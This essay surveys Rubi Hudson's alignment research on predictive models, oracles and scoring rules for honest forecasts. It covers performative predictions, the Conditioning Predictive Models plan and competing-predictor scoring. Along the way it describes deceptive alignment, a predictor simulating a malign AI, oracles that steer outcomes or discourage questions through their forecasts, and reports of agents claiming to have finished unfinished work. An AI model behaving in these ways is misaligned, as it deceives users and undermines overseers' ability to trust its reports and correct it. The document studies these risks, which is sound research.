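# Rubi Hudson on predictive models, oracles and scoring rules for honest forecasts

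## Hudson's starting point: using AI to predict rather than act, 2022 to 2024

Rubi J. Hudson is an economist by training who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Since 2022 he has studied AI systems whose only job is to forecast. Such a system looks safer than one that acts in the world by itself, but people's responses to its forecasts can change what happens. Hudson asks whether a developer can reward a forecasting system so that it gives honest forecasts even when they affect the outcome.

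Hudson came to this subject from economic theory. In the summer of 2022, while an economics PhD student at the University of Toronto, he took part in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. His mentors were Leo Gao and Evan Hubinger, who is best known for work on AI systems that feign good behaviour during training. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), which Hudson wrote with fellow participant Johannes Treutlein, came out of the programme.

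That August he also started a reading group on mechanism design, the study of how to design rules, such as those of auctions and contracts, that lead to good outcomes when people have different incentives and incomplete information. In *Announcing: Mechanism Design for AI Safety* (2022) he wrote that many alignment researchers were enthusiastic about mechanism design but had done little with it, partly because few people knew both fields. The group grew into a small community, MDAIS, and in February 2023 Hudson announced a retreat to draw up its research agenda.

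### Scoring a forecast

An oracle AI only answers questions or makes forecasts and takes no other action. A predictive model is an AI system trained to predict observations, such as the next piece of a text. The word suggestions on a phone keyboard come from a very small predictive model.

To train or pay a forecaster, someone has to grade the forecasts, usually with a proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast once the outcome is known. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), which Hudson co-authored, sets out the definitions that his later work relies on. The forecaster reports a list of probabilities p, one for each possible outcome, and receives the score S(p, i) if outcome i occurs. If the forecaster's true beliefs are q, the expected score S(p, q) is the average of S(p, i) over the outcomes, weighted by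 q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, meaning that no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true beliefs. It is strictly proper if every report other than q has a lower expected score.

Two strictly proper rules come up again and again:

- The log score is S(p, i) = log pᵢ, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With its sign reversed it is the cross-entropy loss on which developers train language models.
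- The quadratic score is S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ², which is equivalent to the Brier score that weather forecasters use.

If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, reporting 70% earns an average of 0.58 under the quadratic score. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging at 50% earns 0.50. The average loss from misreporting is the squared distance between report and belief, Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², which is zero only when the two match. Under the log score, using natural logarithms, the same forecaster averages −0.61 for reporting 70% and −0.76 for reporting 90%.

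All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect whether it rains. A performative prediction changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a highly trusted oracle asked about the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices go up, and if it forecasts a fall, people sell and prices go down, so either forecast comes true.

To describe such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues add a function f that takes each report p to the probabilities f(p) that hold once the report is public. A fixed point is a report for which f(p) = p, a prediction that is still accurate once its own effect on the world is counted. Their example is a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the figure, and the true probability becomes

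f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 30%, the true probability becomes about 25%, so the forecast is wrong as soon as it appears. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are still accurate once published.

Researchers in this area call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the published probability matches the probability that results from publishing it. If the two could differ widely, a reader could conclude nothing from the forecast. But the test is limited, because the bank example has three honest answers, which mean very different futures for the bank's customers. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that, ideally, a powerful oracle would not reason about influencing the world at all.

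### The plan in "Conditioning Predictive Models"

Hudson's first large collaboration in the field, *Conditioning Predictive Models*, appeared early in 2023. The paper examines how one could safely get useful work out of a very capable predictive model. Its five authors, listed in order of contribution, are Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Treutlein, Hudson and Kate Woolverton.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" mostly assumes that a large language model is a system that models the world and works out what text that world would generate. Training on text could also produce other things, such as a bundle of rules of thumb or an agent with its own goals. The authors compare the model to a predictor of camera footage, where the "camera" is the whole process by which events end up as text on the internet and then in the training data.

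The comparison raises a problem. Suppose a camera is trained on a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens that shows it still in place. A model that predicts camera frames will make the same forecast as if the diamond were safe. The model may well represent the theft internally, since it needs a good picture of the world to predict anything, but the forecast does not contain that information. Anyone who chooses plans by their predicted footage therefore risks choosing one that fakes the footage. Paul Christiano and co-authors named the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Hubinger and colleagues had no solution and asked what could be done without one.

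Their answer was conditioning. On this view, a prompt is evidence that a certain text exists. The model infers what state of the world would most probably have produced that text, then predicts what comes next. A small experiment with GPT-3.5 shows the effect. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution, which is a reasonable prediction for most documents with that title. When the heading instead presented the text as a technical report from ARC, Christiano's research group, the same model wrote an introduction to a report that claimed to contain the solution.

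The hope was that a user could condition on evidence that capable people had worked on a problem for years under good conditions, then read the predicted result. The predicted world need not be desirable, because its researchers only have to find an answer that people in the real world can use. The authors consider, for example, conditioning on a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time with no new AI to threaten them.

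### When the predicted author is an AI

The more impressive the text a user asks for, the less likely a human wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990 the best explanation of an exceptionally strong game was two exceptional players, and by 2022 it was a computer. They also had a GPT-3.5 model continue an article on the future of AI, and the continuation ended by stating that an AI had written the piece. If a user conditions on a full solution to alignment appearing next year, a good predictor has to assign some probability to a malign superintelligence having published it to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. This is dangerous even if the predictor is not superintelligent, just as a person doing their best impression of such a system would be a bad source of advice.

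Suppose the model puts the chance that a malign superintelligence already exists in secret at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that human researchers solve alignment this year at 1 in 10,000. The hidden AI could fake any evidence the user might ask about, so that evidence is close to certain if the AI exists. After conditioning on a published solution, the malign explanation is therefore ten times as probable as the human one. This makes it unsafe to condition on anything the model considers less probable than a hidden malign AI.

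The paper considers several ways to keep the model from predicting the output of a malign AI, all with drawbacks. Asking only about the near future leaves less time for a dangerous AI to appear, but also makes a human breakthrough less plausible. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, but a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. Splitting the work into many short predictions keeps each request plausible, but if each run has an independent chance p of predicting a malign AI, the user can expect one after about 1/p runs. The authors conclude that conditioning works at most up to the level of what some group of very able people could achieve in a reasonable time, perhaps five years, because only an AI could plausibly have produced anything more advanced. They hoped this would be enough to help align the next generation of systems.

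Some related evidence suggests that text about AI shapes how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on data with varying amounts of discussion of aligned and misaligned AI. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour notably more common, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects without removing them. The study changed what the models read and measured how they then acted, so it did not test the mechanism that worried Hubinger and colleagues, in which a model infers from the quality of a text that a malign AI must have written it. But the result makes it harder to dismiss the general idea that a model's beliefs about what AIs are like can affect its output.

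### Why prediction looked like the easiest goal

Even a perfect scheme for conditioning a model is useless if the model is not really a predictor. The authors most feared deceptive alignment, in which a system acquires some other goal during training, understands that it is in training, and performs well only so that its developers will deploy it. They thought this was less likely for predictors than for any other kind of capable system they knew of.

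Their main argument concerns simplicity. Any model that performs well, honest or deceptive, needs a detailed picture of the world, but some goals take much more additional information to specify than others. "Satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal, even given a perfect picture of the world, so a training process that favours simple solutions may instead produce a model with a simpler, unintended goal and the ability to hide it. "Predict the next observation" takes very little, so an unintended goal loses its advantage in simplicity. Deception is also less likely because the training objective scores each prediction separately, which gives the model no direct reason to do badly now for a later gain, and because knowing about its own situation improves its predictions of text only slightly.

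The authors saw several weaknesses in this. A predictor must also have a fixed idea of what its "cameras" are, and the added complexity could make training favour a deceptive system after all. Predictions about imaginary worlds are hard to check, so a deceptive model would have many opportunities to lie. They also did not know whether a predictor remains one after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. This training might merely select a particular kind of text to predict, or it might turn the model into an agent. They called the first possibility plausible but uncertain, and the plan's entire safety case depends on it.

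Hubinger has since given probabilities for a similar split. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he recalled that at the start of 2024 he saw a 5 to 10% chance that scaling up pre-trained models alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment, and a 10 to 15% chance that reinforcement learning on top of them would select for misaligned characters.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

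Self-fulfilling prediction is a separate risk, because it arises even if the model is an honest predictor and no malign AI exists in the world it predicts. Training on historical data does not determine how a model will handle its own influence, because its predictions never affected the events in that data. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises it for taking such effects into account. If it does take them into account, it has an incentive to choose predictions that steer events towards outcomes it can predict accurately.

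In the bank example, the three accurate forecasts have expected quadratic scores of 0.82 at a 10% chance of a run, 0.52 at 60% and 0.82 at 90%. A forecaster choosing between them by score would avoid the 60% forecast and be indifferent between a sound bank and a near-certain collapse. This assumes that the forecaster considers only accurate forecasts, which Hudson and his co-authors later proved too generous. Hubinger and colleagues worried that, for a superhuman oracle, the most predictable worlds would be bad ones, because living humans are harder to predict than dead ones.

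The authors give two reasons to doubt that people could avoid bad futures simply by refusing to bring about those that look bad. First, the pressure would then be towards futures that are predictable and look good to whoever reads the forecast, but these may not be good. Second, people often cannot refuse. Everyone who owns shares would prefer the market to rise, but each person who hears that it will fall is better off selling.

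### Hudson's defence of the approach in 2024

A year later the idea had few supporters left. In *The Case for Predictive Models*, Hudson (2024) recalled that another alignment researcher was surprised he was still working on it. He wrote that reactions to the 2023 paper had been mostly positive, but there was little discussion, and even its authors had mostly moved to other subjects. He suspected that this was partly because of the paper's size. It had tried both to introduce a research area and to propose a new method within it, conditioning on hypothetical worlds, and he worried that the background on predictive models had obscured the method. He argued that a model's difficulty with imaginary pasts is a problem for conditioning, and that predictive models can be used without conditioning.

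His own case starts from the claim that strong predictors will arrive whether or not anybody plans for them. Pre-trained language models were then the most capable systems available, and he expected the same approach to extend to images and sound. He also argued, without relying on language models, that any agent that chooses actions by their consequences has to predict those consequences, so it contains a predictive model that one could in principle extract. Conversely, adding a little software that proposes actions and evaluates outcomes turns a predictor into an agent. Superhuman predictors and superhuman agents would therefore arrive at about the same time, and the first laboratory to build either would have to choose which to use.

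He briefly repeated the argument that predictive models are easier to align because their goal is simple. The goal fits in a short equation, a proper scoring rule, and developers can set up training so that each prediction is an independent episode, with no reward from later ones. He claimed that this leaves the easiest version of the alignment problem he knew of, but not that it rules out deception.

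Hudson was most confident that predictive models would be useful. A model could predict what a leading alignment researcher would write, which amounts to producing the research. People could also draw up plans, have the model forecast the results, and judge those results themselves. This only requires the model to forecast better than a human. Predictors were also already used in training general systems, where a reward model predicts how a human judge would rate an answer.

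Hudson listed the hacked camera as the biggest technical obstacle. A commenter suggested that the problem might take a different form, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that future models will predict compressed representations of a scene instead of raw images. Someone would then have to translate those representations into words, and the translation might mention the hacked camera. The second obstacle on Hudson's list was that forecasts can affect their own outcomes, which was the problem he was working on. His approach was to ask for forecasts conditional on each possible response, which later led him to make predictors compete. He thought the largest risk might be that laboratories would build powerful predictors and never use them for prediction.

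The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on *The Case for Predictive Models*, who found the 2023 paper's safety plan extremely dubious. The commenter argued that it is hard to know which hypothetical world a prompt has selected, and that a user who keeps adjusting prompts until the output looks better is back to ordinary trial-and-error training, with no special insight into what the model is doing. Conditioning alone might also draw out less of a model's ability. Suppose that GPT-6 could speed up safety research tenfold if people used every available method to draw out its abilities. Someone who used only conditioning might have to wait for GPT-8 to get the same help, and GPT-8 would be much more dangerous because it would be much smarter.

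Hudson mostly agreed with the criticisms as they applied to the language models of the day, and he agreed that bigger models are riskier. But he expected bigger models to be built anyway and to lead to manipulated observations and self-fulfilling forecasts. He thought that human-feedback training would also become riskier as deception became a real possibility. He wanted to deal with those dangers in advance, whatever people used the models for. That is a reasonable argument for research on predictors, but it does not answer the point about GPT-6 and GPT-8, because if a smaller model can already do the useful work by other means, the certainty that larger ones will follow is no reason to wait for them.

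Developers now train leading models to carry out long tasks as agents, and the complaints about models have changed accordingly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that, on large and difficult jobs, stop early, claim to have finished and play down the problems. Researchers now use the view of language models as predictors mainly to explain where these agents come from. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold that models learn to simulate many characters in pre-training and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic, where they work, has cautioned that this account may fit less well as the later training grows, and that training grew substantially during 2025.

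The 2023 paper's plan for the strongest models therefore belongs to an earlier period, but Hudson's own problem does not depend on that plan. An agent that weighs its options still has to forecast the result of each one, and people who act on an AI's forecast still change the outcome, so it matters whether any scoring rule can keep such forecasts honest.

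## When one predictor can influence the outcome, 2022 to 2023

Training on past events does not determine how an oracle will treat its own influence, so Hudson and Treutlein described the different kinds of system that could result in their post on oracle AI. They thought the safest kind would be "consequence-blind", choosing a forecast without considering what the forecast might cause. They thought training was unlikely to produce one by default, and they did not know how to make it more likely.

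### What training leaves open

An oracle might predict the real world or an imagined one in which nobody sees its forecast. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, had proposed aiming for the latter with what he called a counterfactual oracle. Developers pick a small share of questions at random, hide those forecasts until the events are over, and update the model only on those questions. The model then learns to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer.

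Hudson and Treutlein found that forecasts could still influence the outcomes used to grade them. Users who did not get an answer would probably rephrase the question and ask again, and the second answer could affect the event used to grade the first. Several oracles could also undo each other's protection. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast stays hidden but expects people to read the other one, so each adjusts to the other until both reach a fixed point. Predicting a world in which oracles cannot exist would avoid this, but nobody knew how to train for that, and such a world might be too unlike the real one for the forecasts to be useful.

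Training also leaves open whether an oracle treats each question separately or considers how its answer will affect later questions. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over time gains from being asked many easy questions, and one that minimises its total error gains if people stop asking. Either could give worse answers now to influence what people ask later, or whether they ask at all. Hudson and Treutlein thought it plausible that training would produce oracles that consider one question at a time, but they could not guarantee or test this. Even such an oracle might skew its answers if it reasons about copies of itself, expecting that the copies will do the same and that all of them will benefit.

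Even an oracle that considers one question at a time can influence the answer to that question. Hudson and Treutlein saw some reason to hope that training would favour reporting one's best estimate, since this is simpler than maximising one's score and gives the same results on historical data, but they did not claim that it would. If the oracle maximises its score instead, its report depends on which forecast scores best.

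### Why the honest forecast loses

Hudson and his collaborators worked this out in a forum post and then in the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, published in 2023 at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI. They assume that the predictor knows f, which gives the true probability after each forecast p is announced, and that the person asking does not. The predictor announces the p with the highest expected score S(p, f(p)).

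Suppose an AI forecasts whether a fundraising campaign will reach its target, and potential donors read the forecast. If the AI announces 70%, the true probability is 70%, so 0.70 is a fixed point. Every extra 10 points in the forecast attract enough donors to raise the true probability by 2.5 points:

f(p) = 0.70 + 0.25(p − 0.70).

This influence is mild, and only one forecast is honest. Under the quadratic score, an announcement's expected score is the expected score for reporting the resulting probability honestly, minus the loss from misreporting it. The table shows three possible announcements.

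| Announced | True probability afterwards | Score of an honest forecast at that probability | Loss from misreporting | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.601 | 0.011 | 0.590 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.045 | 0.580 |

The predictor maximizes its expected score by announcing 80%, although it knows that the true probability will then be 72.5%. Exaggerating makes success more likely and therefore easier to predict, which raises the expected score more than the inaccuracy lowers it. Announcing 90% would give the same expected score as being honest.

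A slight exaggeration raises the predictor's score as long as the forecast has some effect on the outcome and the outcome's probability is not exactly 50%. The loss from misreporting grows with the square of the error, so it is almost zero for a very small error, while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration.

### How far the result extends

Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world where that fixed point is the only honest forecast but another forecast scores higher.

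The proof begins with a world in which every forecast comes true as announced. A strictly proper rule gives some accurate forecasts higher scores than others, so the predictor can find a forecast that scores higher than the chosen fixed point. The proof then weakens the influence very slightly, so that the chosen point becomes the only forecast that is exactly accurate. The higher-scoring forecast is now slightly wrong, but its score has barely changed, so it still scores higher than the chosen point.

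For example, the fixed point might be 60% and the slope 0.9, meaning that the true probability moves 0.9 points for each point the forecast moves. Under the quadratic score, the predictor then does best by forecasting 100%. This makes the true probability 96% and the expected score 0.92, against 0.52 for an honest forecast of 60%. Someone checking the predictor's accuracy would find little wrong, because the forecast is off by only 4 points, but the event is now far more likely than it would have been under the honest forecast.

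A second theorem shows that such worlds are typical. If one draws f at random from a smooth distribution of functions, then with probability 1 no score-maximising report is a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The reason is clearest with two outcomes. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p, g its slope and g′ its curvature. At any score-maximising report strictly between 0 and 1,

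p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p).

The left side is the error. It is zero only if the forecast has no marginal influence at that point or G is flat there, and either would be a coincidence. In the fundraising example, the influence is 0.25 and g/g′ is 0.3, which gives the 7.5-point error found above.

With more outcomes, the same quantities limit the error, which is at most the influence times the steepness of the score, divided by its curvature. For two outcomes and a slope of 0.25, the limit is 12.5 percentage points under the quadratic score and about 5.6 under the log score. The error can actually reach these limits for slopes up to one half. In the example with a slope of 0.25, the quadratic score produces its largest error when the fixed point is five sixths. The predictor then reports a probability of 100%, while the true probability is 87.5%. The log score prevents this exaggeration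 because its penalty for ruling out something that then happens is infinite.

### Designing a rule to shrink the error

The formula implies that the error is small when a rule's curvature is large compared with its steepness. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues used an exponential rule, in which G(p) is proportional to e^(Kp). The ratio g/g′ is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the influence divided by K, and a large enough K makes it arbitrarily small.

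The drawback is that the penalties become very uneven. To keep the error below one percentage point when the slope is 0.25, K has to be 25. The penalty for a given small misreport is then about 65 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and about 270,000 times as large at 75% as at 25%. A person paid this way would have almost no reason to take care when the probability is low, and a model trained this way might learn to predict well only when it is high. The authors proved that any rule with such small errors has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

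The exponential rule also gives the predictor a strong preference about what happens. Because G rises with p, an accurate forecast of 90% scores higher than an accurate forecast of 10%. In the newspaper's bank example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true, a predictor scored by this rule would choose a forecast close to 90% and help to cause a bank run. Reversing the rule would make it choose about 10%, and the forecast would be almost perfectly honest either way, but somebody would have to know in advance which outcome to favour.

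Even this remedy fails with three outcomes, because no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every world where the predictor has a given amount of influence. With two outcomes, a forecast can only move up or down. With three, it can also move between forecasts that would have the same expected score if honest. The proof constructs a world in which such a move raises the probability of outcomes that the rule scores highly, so the predictor misreports in that direction.

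The theorem rules out a perfect rule for three outcomes, but not one whose errors are too small to matter. As influence becomes small, the proof guarantees an error of only about 0.013 times the influence.

### How large the errors were in simulation

To see what happens in ordinary cases, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated worlds with five outcomes under the quadratic score. For each outcome, they randomly drew the distribution that would follow if the predictor forecast that outcome with certainty. If the predictor instead spread probability over several outcomes, the result was the average of their distributions, weighted by the forecast probabilities. They generated 1,000 worlds and stopped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes, which left 948.

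The average distance between the score-maximising report and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the error of a forecast that puts one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low. In a quarter of the runs the distance was above 0.138. The reports were on average 0.152 away from the fixed point, so the predictor usually moved the outcome as well as misdescribing it.

These numbers depend on the simulated worlds, in which the predictor had a lot of influence. The reported averages imply a typical influence of about 0.56, more than twice that of the fundraising example, and nobody fitted the worlds to how real people react to forecasts. The more useful finding may be that influence alone predicted the error poorly, with a correlation of only 0.31. The fixed point's distance from an even split between the outcomes predicted it somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.41. So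 a developer who knew only that a predictor had modest influence could not safely conclude that its forecasts were nearly honest.

### Taking the outcome as given

All of this applies to a predictor that takes its own influence into account when it maximises its score. Hudson co-wrote a follow-up post, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 28 January 2023), about predictors that ignore this influence.

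Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that would raise its score, called the gradient. A stop-gradient is an instruction to hold the outcome distribution fixed when calculating the gradient. In the fundraising example, the full gradient at the honest forecast of 70% is 0.2, so training pushes the forecast up. With a stop-gradient, the gradient is zero at 70% and −0.3 at 80%, so training pushes an 80% forecast back down. For ordinary strictly proper rules, the gradient calculated this way is zero only at a fixed point.

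Economists and computer scientists had already drawn a similar distinction. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and co-authors described performative prediction, a general setting in which the choice of a machine-learning model changes the data that the model will face. They distinguished the model with the lowest loss after accounting for its influence from a stable model, which is the best fit to the data it produces. Hudson and his co-authors came across this work only after their first forum post. In their setting, the stable predictions are exactly the honest ones, and they believed they were the first to make this connection.

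Perdomo and co-authors also studied repeated retraining, in which a developer publishes a forecast, observes what happens, fits the next forecast to those results and repeats the process. Under a strictly proper rule, each new forecast equals the true probability that the last one produced. If the newspaper in the bank example starts with a forecast of 50%, its next forecasts fall to about 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and 36.7%, and eventually to 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise to about 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and eventually to 90%.

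Every first forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and every one above it leads to 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% is honest too, but readers overreact near that point, so a small deviation grows by about a fifth in each round. The newspaper ends up with an honest forecast either way, but whether the bank probably survives depends on whether the first forecast was 59% or 61%.

Oesterheld and colleagues still considered this safer than a predictor that maximises its score, because the forecasts are accurate and the outcome depends on an arbitrary starting point rather than on which future scores best. That is an improvement if most of the possible futures are acceptable, or if developers can arrange for only one to be possible. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the safest oracles would make predictions only about things they cannot influence.

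Whether a predictor has a stop-gradient depends on how developers train it. If they adjust each forecast towards the one outcome they observe, the usual gradient calculation treats that outcome as given, which has the effect of a stop-gradient. Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, reward whatever raised the score, including influence over the event, and so lead back to the score-maximising report. Developers can also undo a stop-gradient by accident if they try many training methods and keep the one with the highest total score, because this favours methods that produce influential predictors. Even with the right training, a model may learn some other objective that becomes apparent only on new questions.

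Prediction markets are another way to get nearly honest forecasts, provided every trader is small. A trader who holds many contracts that pay out if an event happens may buy more at a loss when the higher price makes the event more likely. Small traders don't hold enough contracts for this to be worthwhile, so the market price settles near a fixed point.

### Paying only for accuracy

This happens because proper scoring rules give higher scores for more predictable outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found this in two models, each with two possible outcomes. In the first, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the fundraising example, and experts exaggerate their forecasts. In the second, extreme forecasts make the event less certain, and experts forecast too close to 50%. This could happen in an election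 if supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home.

Chan added an audit, with an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the original probability. For the quadratic score in the drift model, the best report is

p + α(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α),

where p is the original probability, α is the share of the distance that the probability drifts and k is the severity of the audit. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.25, the best report is 0.80 without an audit, 0.75 at k = 1 and 0.71 at k = 9. Heavier penalties bring the expert closer to honesty but never all the way.

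Paying the expert a fixed fee and keeping the audit works, because the expert then gains nothing by making the event more predictable. But the auditor needs a way to tell how far a forecast was from the true probability, and Chan did not know how to impose the audit's penalty on an algorithm.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found a way to calculate such a penalty from data. They score a forecast by its divergence, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score for the outcome distribution it produced. A more predictable outcome raises both scores, so the predictor gains no advantage by causing one. In the fundraising example, the divergence under the Brier score is (0.80 − 0.725)², or about 0.006, for the exaggerated forecast and zero for the honest one. In the bank example,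 it is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the predictor has no reason to prefer any of the three.

This is consistent with the three-outcome theorem, which covers rules that score a forecast on a single outcome. Calculating the divergence requires the true distribution, which one outcome cannot reveal. But Boeken and colleagues showed that an unbiased estimate of the divergence is enough to make honest forecasting the best strategy, and for the Brier score, two independent outcomes under the same forecast can provide that estimate. A service that issues the same forecast for many similar cases could use this method. It does not help with one-off events, such as a run on a particular bank, and the forecasts that most worry people about powerful oracles are often about such events.

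The method also needs an honest forecast to exist, which Hudson and his co-authors could assume only when small changes in the forecast have small effects. In a talk on 23 April 2026, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026), Boeken gave an example where a small change has a large effect. A government imposes restrictions if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. No forecast can be right, because any forecast above 50% triggers restrictions that lower the true chance to 25%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%.

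The government could instead ask for two forecasts, one with restrictions and one without, and both could be correct. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules still fail in this case, because the forecaster can steer the government towards the policy whose result is easier to predict. They note in their 2025 paper that Hudson had by then proposed another approach, having several forecasters compete.

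## Making two predictors compete, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Hudson and Treutlein proposed keeping forecasts honest by scoring two predictors against each other, rather than by looking for a better rule for one predictor. Hudson worked out the theory in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) and revised the paper for AAAI, a major AI conference (Hudson, 2025).

The proposal uses conditional predictions, which forecast what will happen if someone takes a particular action. An oracle's forecast affects events through how people respond to it, so a forecast that already specifies the response has no further way to change the outcome. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is a special case in which the response is to ignore the forecast.

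People take only one action, so they can check only one of the forecasts. A predictor can ensure that nobody takes an action by making a false forecast about it.

### Why a single predictor misreports

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010. In their example, a decision maker (the person or system that chooses an action after seeing the predictions) can take action 1, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or action 2, which succeeds with probability 0.25. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast, then gives the predictor a log score for that forecast alone.

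If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes action 1 and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. Suppose the predictor instead gives action 1 a 0.2 chance of success and reports the truth about action 2. The decision maker now takes action 2, and the expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56. Action 2 usually fails, which makes its result easier to predict, and nobody tests the false forecast about action 1.

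Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when a single predictor advises someone who always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule gives the same score for correctly predicting a failure as for correctly predicting a success. A rule that gave higher scores for good outcomes could avoid this limitation, but somebody would have to specify how good each outcome is. Specifying human values that fully is a well-known problem in AI alignment.

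In Hudson's medical example, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As in Boeken's Covid example, no single forecast can be accurate. A forecast of exactly 70% has the highest expected score, but it leaves the patient without extra care. Asking for two conditional forecasts does not help. The predictor scores best by reporting 90% without extra care and something even higher with it, so the extra care looks useless and the patient again does not get it.

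One known remedy is to choose partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a predictor has a strict incentive to be honest about every action if every action has some chance of being taken. The decision maker divides the score by the probability of the action taken. If action 2 has a 1% chance, its score is multiplied by 100 when it is taken, so on average each forecast counts as much as if its action were certain to be taken, and the predictor gains nothing by influencing the choice.

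Chen and colleagues also proved that strict honesty about everything requires this chance. As the probability of an action approaches zero, the decision maker's maximum possible payment grows without limit. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible action if a random draw selects it, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. An action that would probably cause human extinction should have no chance of being taken. But if the decision maker rules out such actions, a predictor can get any action ruled out by predicting that it would probably cause extinction.

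### Scoring each predictor against the other

Hudson and Treutlein kept the ordinary scoring rule but subtracted the competitor's score. Under a zero-sum scoring rule, when the decision maker takes action a, predictor i receives

S(pᵢ, q) − the average of S(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors,

where S is a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, each p is a forecast for action a, and q is the true distribution of outcomes after that action. With two predictors, one gains exactly what the other loses. A more predictable action raises both ordinary scores, and for two equally accurate predictors the increases cancel. Each predictor still does best by being honest about whichever action the decision maker takes, because it cannot change the amount subtracted.

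The decision maker also needs a rule for when predictors disagree about an action. The optimistic decision rule is to use the more favourable forecast. The table uses Othman and Sandholm's example again, with both predictors honest about action 2.

| Forecasts for action 1 | Action taken | Predictor A's expected score | Predictor B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
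| A reports 0.5, B reports 0.2 | 1 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| Both report 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When both misreport, the decision maker takes action 2 and their scores cancel. If A switches to the truth, the decision maker follows A's more favourable forecast and takes action 1. A's ordinary score is then −0.69 and B's is −0.92, so A gains 0.22. The shared misreport is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own forecast.

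Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. Suppose both predictors report that action 2 has a 60% chance of success. If A corrects its forecast to 25%, the decision maker still relies on B's 60% and takes action 2, and A gains about 0.25 from being right.

The decision maker has to be optimistic so that one predictor can bring a good action back into consideration by correcting the other's forecast. If the decision maker went by the less favourable forecast, one predictor could report that action 1 was certain to fail, and nothing the other reported would make it look better.

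### What the main theorem guarantees

Hudson's main theorem covers two or more predictors and any finite set of actions. It assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action. Under the zero-sum scoring rule and the optimistic decision rule, it is an equilibrium for all predictors to be honest about every action. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would have chosen if they had known the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action.

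The proof first shows that each predictor's expected score is zero in any equilibrium. A predictor that is honest about every action never does worse than the others on average, so any predictor can guarantee itself an expected score of at least zero by being honest. Since the scores add up to zero, no predictor's expected score can be above zero in equilibrium.

The next step rules out exaggeration. If some forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is, the decision maker takes an action that at least one predictor has exaggerated. Another predictor can report the truth about that action without changing the choice, because the exaggerated forecast still determines it. The honest predictor would then have a positive expected score, which is impossible in equilibrium.

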